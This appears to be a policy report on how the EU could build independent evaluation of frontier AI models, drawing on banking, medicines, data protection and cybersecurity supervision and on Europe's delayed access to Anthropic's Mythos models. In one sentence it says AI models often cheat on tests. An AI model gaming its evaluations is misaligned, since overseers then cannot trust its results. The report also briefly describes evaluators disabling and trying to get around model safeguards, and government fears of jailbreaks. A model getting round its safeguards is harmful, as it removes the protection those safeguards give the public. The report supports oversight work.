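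Like a strong AI Office, a single EU body would save governments from each paying for the same tests. It could also afford specialists in every major danger, including biology, where the French and German institutes have a gap. Developers would sign one contract and follow one set of security rules.

A separate body would also keep testing apart from enforcement, as the EU does in food safety. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses whether a substance such as a pesticide is dangerous, and the Commission and the member states decide what to do. AI testers with the same independence could publish an uncertain finding without having to defend a fine based on it. The Commission would also find it harder to drop an awkward result during a trade dispute if another body had already published it. But EFSA mostly reviews studies that companies submit, so it is a better precedent for separating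 the two roles than for hands-on testing.

Finally, the body could be independent of national rivalries and of the European Commission's stake in European AI. The Commission says in its Action Plan that it has awarded supercomputing time to a European consortium to develop an advanced open-source model, and that it is working with France and Germany on the European Frontier AI initiative. An evaluator under the Commission's control would therefore be testing models the Commission had helped to build.

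The main benefit of a separate evaluation body is that the officials who decide on a penalty would not also have produced the evidence for it. Signatories of the Code of Practice have to pass external evaluations on to the AI Office, so a developer that fears enforcement would have only slightly more reason to confide in a separate body than in the Office itself.

### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

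The Commission plans something close to such a body. In the July 2026 Action Plan, it promised a dedicated call for an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which it wants to establish in 2027. This would let developers choose a European external evaluator. Since the capacity is meant to build on national expertise, a winning bid could well include members of INESIA or the German institute.

Cybersecurity is the only subject the capacity must cover. The Commission also hopes for early warnings about biotechnology and other areas, but a bidder could apparently meet the minimum with cyber tests alone, which would leave Europe's gap in biology unfilled.

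A developer would use the evaluation body as part of its own risk assessment. The evaluators would first measure what the model can do and then check whether the developer's safeguards work. If the model could take over a simulated network with its safeguards off, the evaluators would switch them on and try to get around them. If they succeeded, the developer could strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test before sending the report to the AI Office.

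The Commission states that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. In EU product law, such a body checks whether a product meets legal requirements and can issue a certificate, which some manufacturers need before selling the product. The AI Act uses these bodies for certain high-risk AI systems but has no equivalent certificate for general-purpose models. The AI Office could still investigate after a good report from the capacity, and a bad report would not by itself block a release. However, a company could advertise a good report as if it were official approval, a problem Wählisch also sees in UK AISI's tests.

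The word "capacity" leaves the legal form open. The Commission could fund a new organisation, a group of existing laboratories or a single company, and only the first would clearly be a separate EU body. On 7 July the Commission was still preparing the call and had not answered questions about it, according to ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA*. No budget, host or opening date appears to have been made public by early December.

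### The ENISA and Joint Research Centre platform

The secure testing platform that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are preparing is instead for organisations that want to use AI to defend themselves. A hospital group, for example, could test how well a model finds and repairs weaknesses in the group's software before giving it access to real systems. The Brussels Times reports that operators in finance, energy, health, transport and public administration will receive the platform's findings.

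Participants will arrange their own access to a model, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. ENISA will control who may use the platform and combine the results. Some tests will take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of real networks. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges, including any that companies offer, and to build new ones only for sectors that have none. The Joint Research Centre already has a platform it could upgrade, which may explain why the Action Plan schedules this facility for the last quarter of 2026, before the evaluation capacity.

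The Commission says the platform will not evaluate models for compliance with the AI Act, because that work requires different skills and resources. The platform therefore could not simply take over if the call for the evaluation capacity ran late. But the platform and the evaluation capacity could share equipment, since evaluators can use a simulated power grid to test how well a model attacks the grid and how well it defends it.

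### The Capgemini consortium

The AI Office has already chosen an outside consortium to help it with cyber risk, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The members are two consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, the measurement laboratory within INESIA. Capgemini leads the group and will model new risks of AI-assisted attacks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments on demand. The consortium could also supply the independent experts for the Office's first formal evaluation of a model.

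ITPro's own reading is that the consortium's work could lead to mandatory audits before developers release highly capable models in the EU. A general audit requirement would need new legislation, because a contract with the Commission cannot impose duties on developers and the AI Act does not require an audit before release.

A public institute with a continuing mission, such as UK AISI, can choose which dangers to study, keep its staff and test tasks from year to year, and publish under its own name. A contractor does the work its client orders, and its knowledge may be lost when the contract ends. Consultancies may also work for AI developers or companies that build on their models, so the AI Office should check for conflicts of interest before each assessment. Contracting does let the AI Office use experienced engineers without recruiting them as officials. Supporters of the arrangement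 also expect private firms and LNE to update their tests faster than state bodies could alone.

LNE's double role should help France and the AI Office use compatible methods, but it would make LNE a poor choice to settle a disagreement between them.

### What experts recommended in 2026

Support for independent testing in Europe is easier to find than support for a new EU body. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (September 2026) comes from a group convened by the German economist Monika Schnitzer, with Daniel Privitera of KIRA as lead editor. Its contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission. The group took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. It does not present the strategy as a consensus, so Bengio and Vestager may not support every proposal.

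The strategy is mainly about how Europe can guarantee its access to frontier AI, especially foreign models, because building its own would be extremely expensive. Krone's *Experten-Papier* reports more than 40 recommendations, including bringing top AI expertise into the EU institutions and making Europe the world market leader in testing and safety technology. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) adds that the group wants governments to include AI threats in their crisis plans. Expertise inside the institutions would most directly strengthen existing bodies such as the AI Office, while leadership in testing technology could come from private companies. Neither article reports a call for a separate evaluation body.

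The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, whose forum first met in April. They mainly discussed computing power, investment and access to foreign models. The summary contains no proposal for an evaluation body, only a general request for the "necessary capacity and structures, within and across institutions". But the experts also observed that in about three years frontier models had gone from struggling with basic tasks to approaching the limits of what current tests can measure. Testers will therefore have to keep writing harder tests. This is expensive for many small teams to do separately, which helps the case for a large testing body.

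In November the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups want Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. They also call for better evaluation infrastructure and continuous monitoring. Their summary does not name a body to do this or mention independence from the Commission, so a well-staffed AI Office could meet the request.

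Von der Leyen has put more emphasis on partnerships. In her September State of the Union speech, she committed the EU to working with Canada, the United Kingdom and others to evaluate and verify advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). A separate EU body could be Europe's contribution to such a partnership, but the Commission could also decide that British testing makes a new body less urgent.

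### Four legal routes

The EU could set up an evaluation body in at least four ways. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who decides | Time before testing starts | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or grant | Commission | About a year from the call | Weak, because the funding expires |
| Designation under Article 84 of the AI Act | Commission | Months, if a suitable laboratory exists | Depends on the laboratory |
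| Joint undertaking | Council, after consulting Parliament | Two years or more; less if an existing one takes on the job | Shared control by the Commission and participating states |
| Agency created by regulation | Parliament and Council | Three to four years | Strongest, if the regulation protects its director and budget |

Under a contract, the Commission specifies the service it buys, while a grant supports a project the recipient has designed. A grant therefore gives evaluators more freedom, but they still depend on the next round of funding, which may be cut. In October 2025 the Commission reduced the budgets of several actions under the Digital Europe Programme, a likely source of money, and cancelled two strands of work to pay for newer digital priorities, according to the programme's amended plan (European Commission, 2026).

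A grant may also be too slow for the 2027 target. EU financial rules normally allow up to nine months between the deadline for applications and the signing of grants. If the call opened in January 2027 and closed in April, the Commission could sign as late as January 2028. To have evaluators at work in 2027, it would need to move faster or choose a team that already exists.

Using Article 84 could save time because it is already law. It requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which test products for the authorities, develop methods and give independent technical advice. The Commission could choose a public laboratory such as LNE or its own Joint Research Centre. But Article 84 is in the part of the AI Act on supervising AI systems, and most of the tasks it lists come from a general product-safety regulation under which such facilities may serve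 only public bodies. If that restriction also applies here, an Article 84 structure could test a model for the AI Office but could not fulfil the main purpose of the planned capacity, which is to work for developers before release.

The EU can create a joint undertaking, a partnership with its own legal personality, to carry out research programmes. Its members can include national governments and companies. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is the closest example. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC from planned "AI gigafactories", according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. An evaluation body on this model could start with the willing countries, but the other nine would need a guarantee of receiving its warnings too. Governments that paid the most would probably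 want the most influence over what it tested.

The gigafactories show how long such projects can take. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. The centres could then take another 18 months to open. An evaluation body should be much quicker to set up because it does not need a huge data centre. In 2024 the Council took only about five months to extend EuroHPC's mandate to AI, and it could try to add model testing in the same way. It would have to present the testing as research, because the treaties do not allow joint undertakings for supervising companies.

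An agency would be the most durable choice. It could have its own director, staff and budget, and the Commission could not close it by letting a contract expire. The Commission and the member states would still sit on its board, as they do at ENISA, so it would not be free of politics. Setting it up could also take years. The Commission proposed the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, the legislators adopted the regulation in May 2024, and the authority began work in mid-2025.

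### What powers an agency could have

The Court of Justice has limited what EU institutions can delegate since its 1958 judgment in *Meroni*. In that case, an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal because the High Authority, the Commission's predecessor for coal and steel, had left much of the scheme to two bodies under Belgian private law. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, but not wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would transfer political choices to a body the treaties did not make responsible for them.

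In Case C-217/04, the United Kingdom challenged the regulation that had created ENISA. It argued that the treaty article on the internal market, now Article 114 TFEU, allowed the EU to harmonise national laws, and that an agency giving advice did not harmonise them. The Court rejected the challenge in 2006, holding that the EU may use this article to create a body that supports harmonisation, provided the body's tasks are closely linked to the harmonised laws.

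Eight years later the Court also accepted an agency with stronger powers. The United Kingdom had challenged a law that gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. In Case C-270/12 the Court upheld this power because the law set precise conditions for its use and courts could review ESMA's decisions. It also accepted Article 114 as the legal basis, even though ESMA could issue binding orders to individual companies.

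An agency that tests models and reports the results would be well within these limits. Its work would support the AI Act, much as ENISA's supports the EU's cybersecurity laws. Parliament and the Council could probably also let it demand access to a model if the law said when and how. A power to ban models based on its own judgment of how much danger society should accept would be far more vulnerable in court. The *Meroni* principle also matters for the Capgemini consortium, which can measure a risk for the AI Office but cannot decide for it whether a developer has broken the law.

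### Experts, delay and fees

A new body would compete with existing employers for a small pool of experts. The AI Office's safety unit has only a little over 40 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, so losing even a few good testers would weaken it. Supporters can answer that one large team uses scarce people better than several small ones, and that a body outside the Commission could recruit people who do not want to become EU officials. This answer holds only if member states send people to the new body and give up some of their own plans. If every country also builds a full institute, more employers will compete for roughly the same number of experts.

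Delay is a stronger objection to a new agency than to a separate evaluation body in general. An agency might take three or four years to set up, and by then freely available models would probably have overtaken the closed models that prompted its creation. But the Commission can start with contractors and the planned evaluation capacity, then make the arrangement permanent if it works. The temporary version may instead become permanent by default, because governments see testing under way and lose interest in making it independent. A fixed date for reviewing the capacity's legal form would reduce that risk.

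Fees are harder to deal with. The Action Plan leaves open who would pay for evaluations. If developers paid for each test and chose their own evaluator, a strict evaluator could lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and the agencies rated many of these investments far too high. A public body could face the same pressure if a grant covered only part of its costs and it had to earn the rest from fees.

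The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes scores that would cover qualifications as well as financial and management independence, and states that evaluators should be free from the developer's influence. The scores could reveal that an evaluator depends on one customer. They would be less convincing for an evaluator that the Commission had funded, because the AI Office would be scoring its own supplier.

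A levy would be safer than a fee for each test. Every developer of a model with systemic risk could pay a yearly amount into a common fund, whatever the evaluators found. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. But in 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. An AI levy would need a clear basis in legislation, which would take time, so public money should fund the body's first years.

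Moving evaluators into developers' offices would create another threat to their independence, besides money. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside testers receive access similar to an employee's over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what such evaluators should be allowed to publish, and whether they need regular rotation and a waiting period between jobs. A permanent EU body could rotate its staff between companies and offer them careers that do not depend on any one company. This would be harder for a small evaluation firm with few clients.

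## What banking, medicines, data protection and cybersecurity show about shared supervision

The EU already shares supervision between European and national bodies in other fields, so there is evidence of how well this works. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks with the help of national staff. National agencies assess new medicines on behalf of the whole EU. In data protection, one national authority leads on each company. In cybersecurity, governments share information but keep control.

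| | Banking | Medicines | Data protection | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the technical work | Joint teams of ECB and national staff | Usually two national agencies for each drug | The authority where the company has its main EU base | National incident-response teams |
| Who decides | The ECB | The Commission, on a European committee's advice | The lead authority, after consulting the others | Each government |
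| Who pays | Banks, through fees | Mainly drug companies, through fees | National governments | National governments, with EU money for coordination |
| How disputes end | Review panel, then the EU courts | New assessment by other experts, then the EU courts | Binding vote of a European board, then the courts | Negotiation, since nobody can overrule a government |

### Banking

The ECB directly supervises any bank with more than €30 billion in assets, and some smaller ones that are very important to their country's economy. The ECB (2026) counted 113 such banking groups in January 2025. National authorities supervise the rest, but the ECB can take over supervision of any of them, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023).

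A joint team supervises each large bank. Its leader is an ECB official, normally from outside the bank's home country, and many of its other members come from national supervisors. Important decisions go to a Supervisory Board on which every participating country has a seat. The Board's proposals take effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects.

The ECB recovers the cost of supervision from the banks, which came to €689.8 million in 2025. About half went on directly supervising the large groups, or roughly €3 million for each. A bank that disagrees with a decision can ask an independent panel to review it. The panel completed 44 opinions between 2014 and 2025, and proposed keeping the decision unchanged in 24 and revoking it in two.

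The clearest success is the fall in bad loans, which borrowers have stopped repaying or probably cannot repay in full. Large banks' bad loans fell by only 13% between the start of European supervision in late 2014 and early 2017, when the ECB published its guidance on the problem. From €866 billion at that point, the total fell by 48% by the end of 2020, according to the ECB (2023). A growing economy also helped borrowers to repay, so the fall was not entirely due to the ECB. The European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* adds that the ECB did not systematically use its powers against banks with poor processes for identifying bad loans.

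The main weakness has been staffing. In 2016 the auditors found that ECB staff led only 12% of on-site inspections at the large banks and that national authorities supplied 92% of the inspection teams, according to EU Reporter. A University of Oxford summary (2016) describes the result as too little ECB control over some important aspects of supervision, despite the ECB's overall responsibility.

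Staffing was still a problem years later. In 2021 the ECB could not find staff for 10% of one set of priority investigations and 26% of another. Nine of the 22 national supervisors were not providing enough people for the joint teams, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The ECB then approved 43 new posts for 2023 so that its own staff could do work it had been buying from consultants.

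The Commission nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the system was working well overall, and the national supervisors it interviewed praised the cooperation. In an interview published by the ECB, the chair of its Supervisory Board said the arrangement could be a model for other policy areas. The national supervisors' praise is stronger evidence than hers, because they had given up power to the ECB and she had an obvious interest in defending the arrangement.

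The AI Office could face the same staffing problem if it led frontier AI supervision with experts borrowed from national governments. Even with full legal authority, it might have to cancel tests because the French or German government needed its experts at home. A written commitment on how many experts each government will lend would help, but the ECB's experience suggests that the Office would also need a core of its own testers.

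### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug throughout the EU can apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and for many types of drug it must. EMA's committee for human medicines, which includes a member from every EU country, chooses two of its members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Each works with a team of assessors, usually from the national agency in their own country. The co-rapporteur's team checks the rapporteur's assessment or makes its own. The committee has up to 210 days to give an opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission makes the final decision and nearly always follows the committee's opinion.

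Company fees supply about 90% of EMA's budget, and EMA pays the national agencies for their assessments. An agency that builds a good team therefore earns money, whereas a national bank supervisor that lends staff to the ECB mostly loses their time. Small countries can take part too, because agencies may form a multinational team in which each covers part of the assessment.

The EU's medicines system can move fast in an emergency. EMA began reviewing the BioNTech-Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19 on 6 October 2020, before the companies had finished their main trial, and examined the data as they arrived. Its committee recommended the vaccine eleven weeks later, on 21 December, and the Commission authorised it the same day. Britain's national regulator was still almost three weeks faster, having allowed the vaccine's use under emergency rules on 2 December. AI evaluators could similarly test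 early versions of a model during training instead of waiting for the finished one.

When a manufacturer disputes the committee's opinion on a medicine, new assessors lead the re-examination. In July 2024 the committee rejected lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, judging that its modest benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The manufacturer asked for a re-examination, and the committee appointed a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur. In November it recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients with a lower genetic risk of these side effects, for whom it found that the benefits outweighed the risks. The Commission authorised the drug in April 2025. A second review of a disputed AI model could likewise allow the developer to release it to vetted security teams but not to everyone.

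### Data protection

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cases that affect people in several countries. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority disagrees with their objections, the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national authorities, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

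Many of the biggest technology companies have their EU headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 295 staff, €29.12 million in state funding and 16,160 new cases of all kinds that year, 45% more cases than in 2024. A lead authority cannot devote all its resources to the companies that matter most to the rest of Europe, because people in its own country also need its help.

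According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, Ireland and France imposed nearly 90% of the value of all data protection fines in 2025. Ireland issued only four fines, including one of €530 million against TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China.

That case also shows how slow the system can be. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry in September 2021 and finished in April 2025. TikTok told the regulator throughout that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China, but in February 2025 it discovered that some had been stored there. The regulator had to open another inquiry. An AI supervisor that relies on a developer's account of its own safeguards could be misinformed in the same way.

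Other countries soon lost patience with Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that about 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved, according to Digital Watch's *Report indicates failure of GDPR enforcement in Ireland*. Spain's authority had produced ten times as many draft decisions on a smaller budget, so a lack of money did not fully explain the backlog. These figures are several years old, and the Irish regulator has since become much more active. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up 43% on the year before, although Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* notes that it received 315 new ones.

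The binding vote has worked better than the investigations. In its case against WhatsApp, Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the Board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million. The other authorities could therefore overrule a lenient lead authority, but the process took nearly three years. Collecting fines takes even longer, because Irish courts have to confirm them and companies often appeal. Ireland has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, and Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling* reported that more than €4 billion remained unpaid.

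The EU has tried two remedies. One is a regulation to harmonise the authorities' procedures. Mondaq's *New regulation to streamline cross border GDPR enforcement* explains that differences between these procedures have often made investigations last for years. The regulation entered into force in January 2026 and will apply from April 2027. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to a year more for complex cases.

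The other remedy was to avoid the same design in the next big law, the Digital Services Act. The Act gives the Commission the main responsibility for supervising platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, partly because governments such as France's did not want another bottleneck in Dublin. This removed the dependence on one small country, but enforcement is still slow because the Commission needs time to build a case that can survive in court. It opened its first formal proceedings under the Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and took two years to reach a first fine of €120 million.

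### Cybersecurity

Member states have "primary responsibility" for responding to large cyberattacks, according to interface's *Navigating the EU Cybersecurity Policy Ecosystem*. Each has at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps victims and analyses attacks. Two networks connect national responders, but neither can give a government orders. The teams exchange technical information through the CSIRTs Network, for which ENISA provides the secretariat. EU-CyCLONe connects the national officials who manage a crisis once it becomes too big for technicians alone.

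Serini (2024) describes information exchange as the essential element that holds these decentralised bodies together. But in a study for the Dutch government, Oldengarm and Mooy found that people were not promptly sharing information about current or imminent incidents, and called for a new platform that would include private companies. Governments have also disagreed about the purpose of the exchange. When the EU was designing a cyber early-warning system in 2023, comments in a Council of the European Union working paper included complaints that the draft law did not explain this purpose clearly enough.

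National control also produces uneven protection. ENISA warned in a 2019 study that leaving the details of the EU's first cybersecurity directive to member states risked fragmentation, according to Professional Security's *CSIRT study*. The EU replaced the directive with stricter rules, NIS2, which governments had to turn into national law by October 2024. A month after the deadline, the Commission began legal action against 23 of the 27 governments for failing to do so fully. Attackers could exploit the delay, and no cybersecurity body could make the governments act faster.

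However, this arrangement requires much less of governments than the other three do. They can join without handing over secrets or accepting another country's judgement, which is probably why all 27 take part. Security services may not accept anything more demanding for classified findings about AI.

### Where frontier AI differs

None of these fields is a close match for frontier AI. The biggest difference is that a bank needs a licence and a new drug needs an authorisation, while a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's approval. A drug company loses sales if the assessment is late, so it has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. An AI developer has less reason to hurry because it can sell its model in the meantime. Copying EMA's procedures would not give AI evaluators its power to keep a product off the market.

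There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than banks. If each of a dozen developers had a permanent supervisory team at the ECB's average cost per bank, the total would be under €40 million a year, although AI specialists and computing time could raise that. It would make little sense to divide so few developers by size between Brussels and national authorities, as the EU does with banks. The small number also makes secrets harder to keep. A bank supervisor can report a weakness in "several banks" without identifying any of them, but if a supervisor reported that one new model could take over company networks, readers could narrow it down to a handful of developers.

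Most of those developers are foreign, which matters more than it does in banking. The ECB can send inspectors to a bank's offices in Frankfurt or Milan, including those of foreign banks' EU subsidiaries. On-site inspections and checks of banks' internal models produced almost 63% of its new supervisory measures in 2025. The AI Office has no express power to carry out on-site inspections for AI models, and much of what it would want to see is in California, so it would have to supervise without them.

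If frontier AI developers were supervised under the data protection model, in the country of their main EU establishment, Ireland could become responsible for most of the leading American ones, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have important subsidiaries in Dublin. Ireland's data protection authority already supervises how large technology companies there use personal data to train AI models, and in 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for this purpose. Overseeing the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons as well would be a lot to ask of one country.

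Speed is another difficulty. Closed models have only a short lead over open-weight ones, so a review as long as EMA's 210 days, or almost seven months, could end just as anyone became able to download a model with similar cyber capabilities. Auditors also criticised the ECB for taking too long to make final decisions on how much capital banks must hold, but a bank's loans change slowly enough for a late decision to remain useful.

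Finally, tests for AI are less reliable than those for medicines. Drug assessors have decades of experience with randomised trials, whereas AI evaluators have only recently learned how often AI models cheat on tests. Even established methods still need outside checks. Many banks calculate part of their capital requirements with models they have built themselves, under detailed EU rules. When ECB investigators examined such models in 2025, they found an average of 16 problems per investigation, and almost half were serious. AI developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk with far less guidance, so a supervisor should expect to find at least as much to correct.

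Bank supervisors have also learned that companies miss their own deadlines. The Commission's 2023 review reports that some banks announced just before an investigation, or at its start, that their model was not ready. The ECB had to cancel these investigations and could not reassign the investigators at short notice. AI release dates change too, so an evaluation team needs other work, such as testing released models, for the weeks when a developer is late.

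### Matching the arrangements to the five tasks

The best precedent for tracking AI capabilities is the bank stress test, in which supervisors calculate how banks would cope with the same imaginary recession. The 2025 test covered 96 euro-area banks under a common framework, and the authorities published the results for each bank. European evaluators could run the same tests in the same way on every major released model, and keep any dangerous details secret. They would need to repeat the tests every few months and replace any that had become too easy.

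Testing individual models is most like assessing medicines. Two teams from different countries would examine each model, and other experts would repeat the disputed parts if the developer or a government challenged the result. Using two teams is especially useful while methods are immature, because a disagreement may reveal a fault in the test. Paying teams for each assessment, ideally from a common fund, would also give more countries a reason to build one. But with only two institutes, France and Germany would have to assess every model, leaving no other EU institute to review their work. The Scientific Panel, outside contractors or UK AISI would have to review it at first.

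Supervision of developers should stay in Brussels. The Irish regulator's record is the best evidence against giving each developer a national lead authority, and the ECB shows that a central body can decide while national experts do much of the work. Novelli and colleagues prefer to split the work between a Commission department and one or more agencies at arm's length, though they note that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department. They also point out that banking authorities have experience of testing machine-learning models, so the AI Office could recruit there as well as from the AI industry. Recruiting from national institutes would be riskier, because a developer may stop confiding in testers who also supervise it.

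Incident reports need two routes. Developers should report directly to the AI Office, since sending every case through the country of establishment would recreate the bottleneck that data protection cases hit in Dublin. Victims are more likely to call their national CSIRT, often without knowing that an AI model was involved. Someone has to compare the two sets of reports, and no existing arrangement does this for AI. The AI Office is best placed to do it, if the national CSIRTs agree to send it enough detail.

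The cybersecurity networks are best suited to handling warnings, because the national teams already know the operators in their countries. The CSIRTs Network also helps to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws that could affect several countries, which means deciding whom to tell, and when, before attackers find out. A warning about a model's new abilities requires the same judgement. A software company can usually fix a flaw with an update, but if a model's weights are public, the only remedy is to strengthen the systems it might attack.

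## Who can obtain access to the models

Supporters of the AI Office expect developers to give it access to their models because it can punish a refusal, while supporters of national institutes expect developers to give institutes they trust earlier access with fewer restrictions. The best available evidence comes from 2026, when several European authorities asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos models and most had to wait or did not get it.

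### How European bodies sought access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said its hacking ability made a wide release too risky. It gave a preview to organisations invited to join Project Glasswing, a programme in which they use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. UK AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It published its results in April, including the results of the simulated network attack.

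The Commission had less success. By mid-May it had been asking Anthropic for access to Mythos for weeks without result, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI was sharing a cyber version of GPT-5.5 with the AI Office. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* notes that Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA officials, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos if necessary.

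Talks sped up at the end of May. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to ask for access to the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that, within days, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU agency with access.

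Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was now to agree terms for secure access. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Some of the delay therefore came from conditions that any careful public body would want to negotiate, and is not evidence that Anthropic distrusted the EU.

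Some European organisations got access without waiting for these talks. Before the United States intervened in June, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access through Project Glasswing, in sectors such as energy, water and health. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* lists France, Germany and Italy among those countries. So an infrastructure operator could be using Mythos while the authorities responsible for protecting infrastructure were still asking for it.

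On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor UK AISI had received.

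| Body | What it received | When | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview and a later version; a part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch; not Mythos 5.1 | From April; Mythos 5.1 still missing in September | Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| AI Office | A cyber version of GPT-5.5 | May | Whether it ever had Mythos |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | September | The terms, the results and access to later versions |
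| Germany's BSI | Contact with Anthropic, but no test of Mythos | As of October | Whether it asked to test the model |
| Project Glasswing members in France, Germany and Italy | Mythos, to find flaws in their own systems | Before 12 June | Who regained access, and when |

The terms of ENISA's access to Mythos do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether ENISA can switch off any of the model's safeguards and whether it may share its results with the AI Office. If it may not share them, the AI Office could be supervising Anthropic without knowing what ENISA has learned about Mythos's capabilities.

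### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, while ENISA was still negotiating, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. These are versions of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for selected cyber defenders.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company that a particular product needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented for the US government to apply such controls to AI models and to the service of providing access to them. US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It made no exception for allies, and Chatham House's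 *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, according to the University of Surrey, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which found minor flaws that other public models could also find. It added that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger. But if its account of the testing is right,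 cooperating with two governments' testers did not protect it from a ban days after launch, so other developers have less reason to expect such protection.

The US government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the partners as more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence.

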